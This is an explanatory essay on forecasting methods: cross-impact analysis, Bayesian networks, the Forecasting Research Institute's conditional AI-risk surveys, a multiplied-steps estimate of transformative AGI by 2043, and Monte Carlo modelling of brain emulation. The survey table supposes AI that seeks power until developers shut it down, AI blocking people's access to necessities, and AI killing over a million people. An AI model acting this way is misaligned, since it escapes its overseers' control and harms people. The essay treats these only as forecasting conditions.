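When experts' answers conflict, someone has to change them, and it is often unclear which answer is wrong. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) uses a computer to find scenario probabilities that fit the answers as a whole, even if some are inconsistent. Roponen and Salo tried the method with the Finnish Defence Forces, which wanted to know how 3D printing might affect them.

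Roponen and Salo ask how many times more likely one event becomes when another is known to happen. In the scanner example, the theory's chance rises from 40% to 70% given the scanner, a multiplier of 1.75. The scanner's chance rises from 50% to 87.5% given the theory, which is the same multiplier. Because the multiplier is always the same in both directions, each pair of events needs only one answer, so ten events need 45. However, the answers can fit together well and still be inaccurate.

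Another approach, *cross-impact balances*, uses no probabilities. Experts rate how strongly each outcome favours or opposes each other outcome, typically from −3 to 3. A scenario counts as consistent if, for every factor, the rest of the scenario supports no alternative outcome more strongly than the one chosen. Salo and colleagues object that this test can reject almost every scenario. In one published example, only three of 324 possible scenarios passed, and some possible sets of ratings leave no consistent scenario. The method also can't estimate how likely a technology is to arrive by a given year.

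*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies cross-impact balances to the period from 2025 to 2050, with AI systems as the experts. It adds random shocks to test whether the consistent scenarios hold up. Simulated experts can answer 1,560 questions without getting tired. But if they all run on similar models, they are likely to make similar mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

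### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* reduces the number of questions experts must answer, because they need to consider only direct links between events. It is a diagram with arrows to each event from the events it directly depends on. Each event also has a table giving its probability for every combination of the events it depends on happening or not.

Suppose funding has a 50% chance of being strong. With strong funding, each of three enablers has an 80% chance of being ready by 2040. With weak funding, each has a 20% chance. If funding is the only link between them, the chance of having all three is

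0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

Each enabler still has a 50% chance overall, so assuming independence would put the chance of having all three at 12.5%. This network requires seven probabilities, one for funding and two for each enabler. With ten enablers, it requires 21. The chance of having all ten is then 5.4%, about 55 times the figure under independence.

The network can also be used to separate a common driver from spillover if its arrows represent causes. If the scanner is ready by 2040, funding was probably strong, which raises the theory's chance from 50% to 68%. If an outside donor paid for the scanner, the theory's chance stays at 50% unless another arrow runs from the scanner to the theory.

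The network needs fewer estimates because it omits some arrows, so its accuracy depends on those omissions being right. If the enablers also compete for the same engineers, the network above overstates the chance of having them all. An event with many incoming arrows also needs a large table, since ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations. The table is simple if all ten are necessary, because the event's probability is then zero in every row except the one where all ten are present.

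### Conditional questions about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has used simplified Bayesian networks to study disagreement about AI. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions. They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000.

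The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then answered some of them, giving the chance of each event and the chance of extinction if it happened. The survey prompted participants to revise incoherent answers. Without assuming that any of the events happened, the average estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.25% among the superforecasters and about 17% among the experts.

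| Condition | Superforecasters: chance of condition | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Experts: chance of condition | Experts: risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI blocks many people's access to money, voting, travel or other necessities, by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years, to 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 17% | 1.2 |
| Experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 39% | 1.9 | 25% | 0.8 |
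| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6% | 23.2 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| AI investment is high but safety indicators are poor, by 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |
| No AI exists that is both highly capable and apparently safe, by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 46% | 1.5 |

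The multipliers are averages of individual answers, so a single person can dominate them. For the first condition, one superforecaster raised their estimate of the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven hardly changed theirs on average. The group averages are also inconsistent with each other, because an event with a 16% chance can't multiply another event's probability by more than 6.25. Averages can break this limit even when each person's answers satisfy it.

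The last row shows a correlation without the expected cause. The superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction risk when asked to assume a lack of safe, capable AI, even though that lack sounds like bad news. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the condition as evidence that highly capable AI of any kind would not exist. The same difficulty affects forecasts of what would happen if a government adopted a policy, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists among the institute's projects. Governments may adopt a strict policy because the danger is already high, so risk could be higher where the policy is adopted, even if the policy helps.

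Seven superforecasters also considered all 16 combinations of four conditions: blocked access, feasible pathogens, mass deaths and power-seeking. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction was now 0.94%, partly because two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold since the first survey. If all four conditions came true, the group's estimate would be 10.7 times as high. Multiplying the four separate figures in the table would imply an estimate about 1,400 times as high, which would exceed 100% from either survey's starting point. The two surveys averaged answers differently, which explains some of the gap. The conditions also overlap, because forecasters would learn less from a power-seeking incident if an AI had already killed a million people.

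The two groups also differed in what would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which covers a related project by the institute, reports that sceptics responded mainly to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. For the more worried group, the most informative questions tended to be about whether researchers could make AI pursue the intended goals. The samples are small, and the organisers recruited mostly worried experts and sceptical superforecasters, so the figures don't represent experts or superforecasters in general.

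The surveys cover the consequences of AI, not when it will arrive, but their design would also work for questions about enablers. A forecaster could ask experts for the chance of having enough chips by 2030, then ask again assuming there will be enough electricity. The surveys' revenue question is the closest to a question about enablers, since revenue pays for several of them at once.

Checking the answers will be slow. In August 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series that pairs the extinction question with four of the conditions. Forecasters give one probability of extinction if a condition comes true and another if it doesn't. Only one of those cases will happen, so nobody can score the other forecast. The series stays open until 2100.

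## Multiplying the probabilities of necessary steps

Cross-impact analysis needs 90 estimates for ten events. A forecaster who only wants the probability that all ten happen needs just ten estimates. The forecaster puts the events in order, estimates the probability of each one assuming all the earlier ones happen, and multiplies the results. If the estimates are right, there is no need to adjust separately for correlation.

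In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of the steps they considered necessary and estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They wrote the essay for a contest run by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance between about 10% and 45%. A long online debate followed, mostly about whether multiplying the steps was a fair method.

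### Ten steps to 0.4%

The contest was about AI that people could quickly train to do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must already be in wide use by 2043. They set the price limit at $25 an hour, covering computing, a share of the training cost and a robot body if the job needed one. They called AI that meets this standard "transformative AGI". The definition excludes AI that is as clever as any person but costs thousands of dollars an hour to run, as well as cheap AI that can do only half of all jobs.

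They gave each step a probability that assumes success in the steps above it. Later in the essay they repeated the exercise for 2100.

| Step | Chance by 2043 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
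| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause or advise a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't cause too long a delay | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't cause too long a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't cause too long a delay | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

For 2043, the calculation is

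0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.004

The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to 1.06%, so the chance would be only about 1% even with no risk of regulation, war or any other disruption.

Ten steps at 58% each would give the same overall probability as these ten. At 80% each, the overall probability would be 11%. A forecaster who is moderately too pessimistic about every step can therefore underestimate the overall probability by a factor of 25 or more.

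The lowest figure, 16%, comes from comparing AI with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. Renting enough 2023 chips to match that would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour, so the cost had to fall about 100,000-fold to get below their threshold of $25 an hour. Better chips could provide part of the fall, and an AI that needed less computation than a brain could provide the rest. They gave chips a 48% chance of becoming at least roughly 100 times as cost-effective. They were very unsure how much computation an AI would need, so they spread probability evenly over ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more. Then they added up the probabilities of all the combinations of chip improvement and computation that met the threshold.

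The grid is coarse, and on their figures several combinations cost exactly $25. Counting those as successes would raise the step's probability from 16% to 25%.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" considers seven equally likely levels of need for chips and power, ranging from under 100,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) to over a billion. It estimates that industry would almost certainly meet the lowest levels and almost certainly miss the highest, and the average chance of meeting the need across all seven is 46%. For war, it multiplies a 40% chance of a severe war by a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2043, which gives a 30% chance of failure at this step.

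### Do the figures assume the earlier steps?

Several critics objected that the steps are positively correlated. If AI needs little computation, for example, it will be cheap to run and the world will also need fewer chips. Multiplying the steps' separate chances would then give far too low an answer. If the ten figures were separate chances, strong enough correlation between the steps could raise the chance of all ten to as much as 16%, which is the smallest figure in the list and 40 times the published answer.

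Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had already assumed success in the earlier steps in their figures. They wrote that their estimate for chips and power would have been substantially lower without that assumption. The same assumption led them to increase their estimates of some risks. They judged war more likely if the technical steps were going well, because a country that saw a rival close to transformative AGI might attack.

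This reply is right in principle, and the figures support it in one place. The separate chances of making enough chips and enough power are 51% and 57%, which multiply to 29%. But both needs depend on how much computation AI requires. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders paired a low need for chips with a low need for power, and a high need with a high one, the joint chance rose by more than half, to 46%.

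They handled the link between cost and chip production less well. By their own figures, an AI that costs less than $25 an hour to run would need at most about 3 million wafers to do a tenth of the world's work. Yet in the chip step they put three-sevenths of the probability on needing 100 million wafers or more. If running the AI were the only use for the chips, their odds would imply a chance of about 70% for this step instead of 46%. They included the higher levels because training might take as many as a billion wafers. But an AI that is cheap to run is probably cheaper to train as well, so 46% still looks too low once the cost step has been met.

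The estimate for war has a similar problem. It depends mainly on the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made nearly all advanced AI chips. One critic pointed out that, by this step, the calculation already assumes the world has expanded chip production enormously, so Taiwan would probably matter much less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate was perhaps too closely tied to where companies make chips today.

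The correction has little effect on the final answer. If a severe war had a 40% chance of causing too long a delay, instead of 75%, the war step would rise from 70% to 84% and the final answer from 0.40% to 0.48%. Removing the risk of war altogether would raise the answer only to 0.57%. The exchange is more useful as evidence about the method, because it shows that two careful forecasters based their estimate partly on the present world even though they knew, and said in the essay, that they had to imagine a changed one.

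The same critic noticed that the list includes shocks that slow AI down but none that speed it up. Governments might race to build it, an expensive early AI might make key scientific discoveries, or rapid economic growth might bring in much more investment. Suppose each of these has a 5% chance of producing AI by the deadline in a world that would otherwise miss it. The total then rises from 0.4% to about 14.5%, or to 3.3% if each chance is only 1%. The critic accepted that speeding AI up enough would be difficult if most worlds miss the deadline by decades, as the essay's figures suggest. Sanders agreed that the essay hadn't given these possibilities any explicit probability, and that doing so leads to much higher numbers.

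### When a surplus can make up for a shortfall

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had a deeper objection. He argued that the essay sets a separate bar for each part of the problem, when an unusually good result in one part could make up for a poor result in another. He compared this to adding five normally distributed numbers and asking whether the total will be above its average. The chance is 50%. Someone who requires each of the five to beat its own average will instead calculate

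(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

Sanders replied that the essay multiplies conditional probabilities. Christiano correctly answered that this doesn't help. If the five numbers are independent, each still has a 50% chance of beating its average given that the others have, so the product is still 3%. That is the correct chance that all five are above average, but the question was about the total. Conditional probabilities account for correlation between necessary steps, but they can't fix a list that includes steps that aren't strictly necessary.

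Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did let a surplus offset a shortfall in the cost step, which shows how much this can matter. They gave a 48% chance that chips would become about 100 times as cost-effective, and a 20% chance that the AI would need no more than about a thousandth of a brain's computation. If they had required both separately, multiplying the two would have given just under 10%. They got 16% because they also counted worlds where an AI that needs very little computation makes up for less cost-effective chips, or the reverse.

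Christiano acknowledged that this part of the essay allows for such trades. His objection is stronger against the steps that remain separate. How good a robot must be depends on the AI that controls it. He thought a powerful enough AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than a human's. Better training methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. The essay sets a separate threshold for robots, algorithms and chips, so it counts some scenarios as failures even though they would have succeeded overall.

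Such trades have limits. No algorithm runs without electricity, and an AI can't stack shelves without some kind of body. A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of meeting minimum requirements like these, as long as each requirement is set at the true minimum and not at the level that seems typical.

### Long chains mislead in both directions

Some critics thought the essay was an example of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and so roughly a 2% chance of surviving all six. Trump won the nomination the following year.

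Yudkowsky thought three mistakes produce such forecasts:

- **People don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding.** A candidate who had survived five of Silver's stages would have shown that the original view of his chances was wrong, so the sixth should no longer look like a coin toss.
- **People are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%.** A longer list then produces a lower answer. A step with a 50% chance can be divided into two steps at 71% each, but a forecaster who gives each half a cautious 60% will get 36%.
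- **People forget other routes.** The outcome may be possible even if one of the listed stages never happens.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed Silver's forecast in the essay. They argued that their steps are general enough to cover many routes to transformative AGI, and they cited the 41% for 2100 to show that the method doesn't always produce small numbers. It does show that, but the nine steps for 2100 have an average probability of about 90%, and even the strongest possible dependence between them would raise 41% only to 75%. The same assumption would raise the 2043 estimate fortyfold, so the 2100 result is weak evidence about whether 0.4% is reasonable.

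Yudkowsky's case isn't conclusive either. Another participant in the debate objected that he used only two examples, and that the outcome of one of them, cryonics, won't be known for a long time. Nobody seems to have collected enough such forecasts to find out how often multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low an estimate.

An experiment reported by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in 1973 found evidence of the opposite error. People chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. One bet paid if a single draw, with a 50% chance, was red. Another paid only if seven draws in a row, each with a 90% chance, were all red. Most people preferred the second bet, though it wins only 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the time. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later suggested that people start from the 90% and don't adjust far enough down. Because 48% is so close to 50%, the preference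 shows that people overestimated the second bet's chances, but not by how much.

Bar-Hillel also offered a bet that paid if at least one of seven draws was red, with a 10% chance of red on each draw. The bet wins 52% of the time, yet most people preferred the 50% bet. People therefore tend to underestimate the chance that one of many unlikely routes will work, which fits Yudkowsky's third point.

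People tend to be too optimistic when they judge a long chain of steps as a whole and each step looks likely to succeed. The merge bias in the Navy's missile schedule was a related error. People are more likely to be too pessimistic when they list many steps, estimate each probability by judgement and multiply the estimates. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the exact odds of each draw, and the draws were independent. A forecaster of AI, by contrast, knows neither the odds nor how the steps depend on each other, and each extra step is another chance to set a probability too low.

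Allyn-Feuer and Sanders see multiplication as a way to correct the optimism that Bar-Hillel found. They had expected an answer below 10% but were surprised by how low it was. A forecaster surprised by such a result could group the steps differently, for example by directly estimating the chance that the first five all succeed. If that estimate is much higher than the 1.06% from multiplying their probabilities, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and comparing them may reveal which step was given too low a probability or isn't needed.

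### The ten steps in late 2026

By December 2026, about three and a half of the forecast's twenty years had passed. It is too early to score the final answer, but there is now evidence on most of the steps.

**Algorithms (60%).** Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their doubts on slow progress in walking robots, simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, self-driving cars, and automated reading of medical scans. Simulating the worm is still an unsolved problem. Driving has gone better, and by spring 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast is that AI will probably outperform the best human researchers in 2027. That is easier to achieve than transformative AGI because it doesn't require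 robots or set a price limit. Even so, the estimate of 60% by 2043 now looks too low.

**Fast learning (40%).** The concern was that people take 20 or 30 years to learn skilled work by doing it, and that an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a person can. This has turned out to be a smaller obstacle for work on a computer. Developers train models in months on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and every copy of a trained model has the same skills. There is much less evidence for physical work and for jobs where the results take years to appear.

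**Cost (16%).** For many kinds of writing, programming and calculation, running an AI already costs far less than $25 for each hour of human work it replaces. The step requires this for nearly all work, so these cases don't settle it, but they cast doubt on the essay's comparison with the brain. Christiano estimated in 2023 that driverless cars used about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If driving takes even 1% of a person's brain, the essay's figures imply at least 10¹⁸, 10,000 times as much. Sanders called this an excellent argument but replied that the cars couldn't handle unfamiliar places and unusual situations as people can. Driverless services have since spread to more cities, which weakens his reply, though companies still prepare carefully for each city.

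Chips have also improved faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They calculated that the trend at the time, about 27% more computation per dollar each year, would bring a 38-fold improvement in 15 years. Epoch AI's newer figure is 49% a year, which would bring about a 400-fold improvement if it lasted that long. With chips that good, the essay's own distribution of computing needs would give this step a probability of about 30%.

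**Robots (60%).** The essay's scenario required robots that cost about $200,000 or less, and about 40 million new ones a year. Price now looks like the easier requirement to meet. The Chinese company Unitree began selling a small humanoid robot for about $16,000 in 2024, but it can't do most manual jobs. Nobody makes anywhere near 40 million humanoid robots a year.

**Chips and power (46%).** Early in 2023, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was selling about $16 billion of data-centre equipment a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered a scenario in which those sales kept growing by 50% a year, and called it aggressive. Sales have grown much faster than that, reaching $51 billion in the three months to October 2025 alone, though chip production grew by less because prices also rose. Power is further from the level the essay said was needed. The largest AI data centres are approaching one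 gigawatt, while the essay estimated that doing a tenth of the world's work would take between 30 and 3,000 gigawatts, even with chips 100 times as efficient.

No government has stopped the development of general AI, and no war has cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona at the end of 2024, although most of its production is still in Taiwan. If the risks were spread evenly over the period, getting this far without one of the five disruptions would raise the chance of avoiding them all from 38% to about 45%.

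Suppose a forecaster now gave 90% to algorithms, 80% to fast learning, 30% to cost, 60% to robots, 70% to chips and power, and 45% to avoiding disruption. The product is about 4%, ten times the original, although no single figure has more than doubled. If the forecaster decided that existing robots were good enough for a sufficiently capable AI, the product would rise to about 7%. The lowest figure would still be the 30% for cost. That figure depends mostly on how much computation a brain does, which nobody has measured.

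## Brain emulation: simulating which enabler arrives last

The amount of computation in a brain matters even more for brain emulation, because an emulation has to reproduce that computation in detail. In 2014, Anders Sandberg treated this amount and the other unknowns as random numbers, simulated the arrival of brain emulation 100,000 times, and counted how often each enabler came last.

### How much computing an emulation needs

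The simulation builds on the 2008 roadmap, which Sandberg and Bostrom wrote after a workshop in Oxford. They thought engineers could scan a brain, turn the scan into a model and run it without understanding how the whole brain produces thought. The engineers would still need to know what each part does, and nobody knows how small the parts in the model have to be.

The roadmap lists 11 levels of detail, from coarse to fine. For most of them, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power required and a range for the year when $1 million would buy it. They extrapolated the earlier year in each range from supercomputers and the later one from ordinary computers.

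| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Year affordable for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| 10 | Also the position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

Most of the workshop's participants expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. Emulating at level 5 instead of level 4 delays the hardware by 14 to 26 years, while raising the budget to $1 billion brings it forward by 11 to 19 years.

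### One simulated future

These are dates for hardware alone. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added the other enablers. Each of his simulated futures had seven random or calculated parts:

1. Draw the level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5, with a standard deviation of about one level.
2. Multiply the number of parts at that level by the computation each part needs. This gives the total requirement, C.
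3. Draw a computing budget, B, from $1 million to $1 billion. A budget of $1–10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
4. Draw a future course for computing power per dollar, M(t).
5. Draw the year when serious research on brain-scale scanning begins. Each of the next 30 years is equally likely.
6. Add a scanning delay with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, making any negative draw positive.
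7. Add a neuroscience delay with a standard deviation of 30 years, counted from the same starting year.

The hardware is ready in the first year that M(t) × B reaches C. Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

For the fourth step, Sandberg repeatedly sampled past data on computing power at random and fitted an S-shaped curve to each sample. Such a curve rises quickly and then levels off, as computing power must if computers approach physical limits. Some of the curves level off too low for an emulation ever to be affordable.

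He based the scanning delay on projects such as sequencing the human genome. He found neuroscience the hardest to estimate, because researchers won't know which past projects it resembles until they have learned a great deal about the problem, which will be too late to help a forecaster.

### When emulation arrives, if it does

Sandberg ran the simulation with two sets of data on computing power. The main set came from Koh and Magee (2006) and the older one from Nordhaus (2001).

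| | Main data | Older data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs where emulation never arrives | 20% | 51% |
| **Runs where it arrives** | | |
| Median date | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% |
| **All runs** | | |
| Hardware last or never good enough | 65% | 67% |
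| Neuroscience last | 28% | 25% |
| Scanning last | 6% | 8% |

The last three rows follow from the others. They include every failed run under hardware, because a run fails only when the hardware never becomes good enough.

The median of 2064 excludes failures. Including them lowers the chance of emulation by 2064 to about 40%, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) omits this condition when it gives the chance as about 50% by 2064 and credits the figure to the 2008 roadmap.

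With the older data, emulation is less likely ever to arrive. Among the runs in which it does, it arrives five years earlier than with the newer data, and neuroscience is the most common last enabler. Most of that difference comes from the runs that drop out. When computing levels off early, the runs in which a brain needs a lot of computation never reach emulation. The remaining runs need less, so their hardware is ready sooner and neuroscience is more likely to arrive last. Across all runs, hardware is the limit about two-thirds of the time with either set of data. Fewer than half of the runs with the older data succeed, so there is no overall median date for them.

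Sandberg also tried a steady exponential curve for computing that never levels off. It follows the long-run trend but misses the faster improvement after 2000, so this change alone moves the median date 51 years later, to 2115, and hardware usually arrives last.

### Dependence inside the simulation

Scanning and neuroscience share a starting year, which gives their arrival dates a correlation of roughly 0.3. If each had its own random starting year, the second to arrive would come about a year later on average. The effect on emulation is smaller because hardware is often the last to arrive.

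Sandberg left out feedback between scanning and neuroscience, although he thought progress in each would probably speed up the other. This makes his date too late. If feedback only made the two dates early or late together, it could bring his date forward by at most about two and a half years, the average wait for scanning once neuroscience is ready. It could bring the date forward much more if better scans shortened the neuroscience itself.

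He drew energy efficiency separately from computing power, though chips that are cheap for their speed will probably be efficient too. The separate draws don't affect the date, because he calculated how much energy an emulation would use but didn't require that anyone be able to supply it. In some runs, one emulation needed more than the world's electricity production, so leaving out a limit on energy supply makes the date too early. If he had added the limit but kept the separate draws, he would have paired good computing with poor efficiency too often, and the date would have come out too late.

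The simulation also draws the budget and the starting year independently. A government keen enough to spend $1 billion on computing would probably start the research early too, so drawing them independently makes the forecast date slightly too late.

In the simulation, the level of detail affects only the hardware, but Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that a finer model also needs a more detailed scan, though less understanding of biology, since the behaviour of molecules is better known than the behaviour of brain regions. If the brain turns out to need a fine level, hardware and scanning will both tend to be late, while the theory may be easier. The link between hardware and scanning brings the average date forward, and the opposite link between those two and theory pushes it back. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

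Two other simplifications concern hardware. Sandberg assumed that memory would be sufficient many years before processing power, which makes the forecast date too early if memory is the real limit. He also required the emulation to run at the speed of a living brain, though a slower one could arrive sooner.

The dependence that can be estimated from his figures shifts the forecast by a few years at most, compared with 51 years for the choice of curve and a decade or more for a change of one level of detail.

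### Warning time and the computing surplus

Two futures can have the same arrival date and very different consequences, depending on which enabler was last.

If hardware is last, people will have plenty of warning. Researchers will already know how to scan and model a brain, and will emulate small ones while they wait for bigger computers. By the roadmap's figures, a mouse emulation would come 11 to 19 years before a human one. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades of little apparent progress and after most people had stopped watching the field. If scanning is last, there may be only a few scanned brains at first, and many copies of each.

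If the breakthrough in scanning or neuroscience comes late, computers will also be better than they need to be. Suppose $1 billion of hardware could run one emulation in 2050, but the theory isn't ready until 2070. At the roadmap's slower rate of improvement, a factor of ten every 6.4 years, the same money would run about 1,300 emulations by then, and the hardware for one would cost about $750,000.

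Sandberg measured this surplus as the number of emulations that $1 million could run on the day the first one became possible. He chose $1 million as roughly the price at which an emulation could compete with a human worker. When hardware arrived last, the number was between 0.001 and 1, because the project's budget could only just pay for one emulation. When another enabler arrived last, the surplus was most often below 1,000, but it exceeded several billion in the top quarter of cases and 10¹⁶ in the top tenth. The owners could use a surplus to run more copies or, within limits, to run them faster.

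Sandberg questioned how seriously to take the extreme cases, and there is good reason to discount them. By 2100, the most optimistic 5% of his curves exceed 3 × 10⁵² operations per second per dollar, while the theoretical limit he cites for a kilogram of matter is about 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

Correlation between the enablers reduces the surplus, because enablers that arrive close together leave less time for computers to improve while the others catch up. So a forecaster who wrongly assumes independence will tend to expect emulation to arrive later and more abruptly than it does.

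### A fourth enabler, and those nobody listed

*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) lists four enablers. Three match the roadmap's, and the fourth is a simulated body and environment.

Adding that fourth enabler should hardly change the date. Sandberg and Bostrom counted it as part of running the model and judged it no major obstacle. They estimated that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP per second, less than a thousandth of what even a level 4 brain needs.

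The larger disagreement is about scanning, which arrived last in only 8% of Sandberg's successful runs. Eth and colleagues were most uncertain about a tiny probe that could collect data from neurons in a living brain. The disagreement is partly about definitions. Sandberg's scanner images a brain once, whereas recordings from a living brain would also help researchers work out what neurons do, which he counted as neuroscience.

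Eth and colleagues described four scenarios and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation exists by 2063 and people use it fairly cooperatively. The most likely of four scenarios can have a probability of 30%, so this judgment isn't necessarily more confident than Sandberg's 40% chance by 2064.

Both lists may be too short. Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts of brain emulation cover only a fraction of the technologies it needs, and that they may predict too early a date because they omit a slow one. Memory turned out to be one of these slow, omitted technologies.

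### The enablers in 2026

**Hardware** has improved enough that raw speed is no longer the main problem. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, mainly because data moved too slowly between processors. It also had only about 600 connections per neuron, five to ten times too few, and the researchers guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with very simple model neurons would take about 20,000 current processors. The largest AI data centres have many more, but a more detailed simulation could still put the hardware out of reach.

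Scanning has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron's wiring cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The largest map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026), covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Checking the computer's tracing costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents, whose neurons are larger and more complex. Schons calculates that the full cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron to map a mouse brain for $1 billion, and to one cent per neuron to map a human brain for the same amount.

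Of the fields that brain emulation depends on, neuroscience is the furthest behind. A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds or how its connections change with experience, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, and for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the record is around half. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording whole mammalian brains at the level of individual neurons will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Without such recordings, modellers would have to infer what neurons do from their structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

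The worm C. elegans is the best evidence about which enabler is delaying brain emulation. Researchers have its wiring diagram, and even computers of the 1980s could have run a simple model of every neuron in it, but nobody can yet emulate it faithfully. Researchers probably don't know enough about the neurons themselves. This one small animal doesn't settle the question for humans, because it is unusually hard to record from. It twists as it crawls, and its head moves too quickly for current tracking methods.

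Fruit fly emulation has the same gap. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of 139,255 fly neurons that made a simulated body walk and groom itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has no rules for changing its connections, so it can't form memories. Gaming hardware can run a model of that size, so a bigger computer wouldn't fix this.

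Some projects with similar names have different goals. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. These images are far too coarse to show single neurons, so a successful model would not count as emulation in the roadmap's sense.

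Sandberg's starting year also needs revising, but whether it should be earlier or later depends on what counts as a start. His simulation's average starting year was 2029. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme to prepare for mapping a whole mouse brain. If that counts, research began six years before his average. If only a programme aimed at the human brain counts, nobody has started, and the average of the years remaining in his range is about 2035.

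Schons estimates that a convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that a human one will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic, says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years, and makes both conditional on first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals. Copying a particular person, as the roadmap's fuller definition requires, would take longer.

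### AI as a common driver

Sandberg's simulation has no random variable for AI that can do research. Software has already removed much of the work of checking scans. According to Schons, Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system that traces neurons through brain images, reduces human checking about 80-fold.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides emulation into scanning and "functionalization", which means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. It calls these largely independent technical challenges. But it also argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove most of the non-physical obstacles to both, so their arrival dates are not independent. AI could trace neurons almost for free, design better experiments and write faster simulations.

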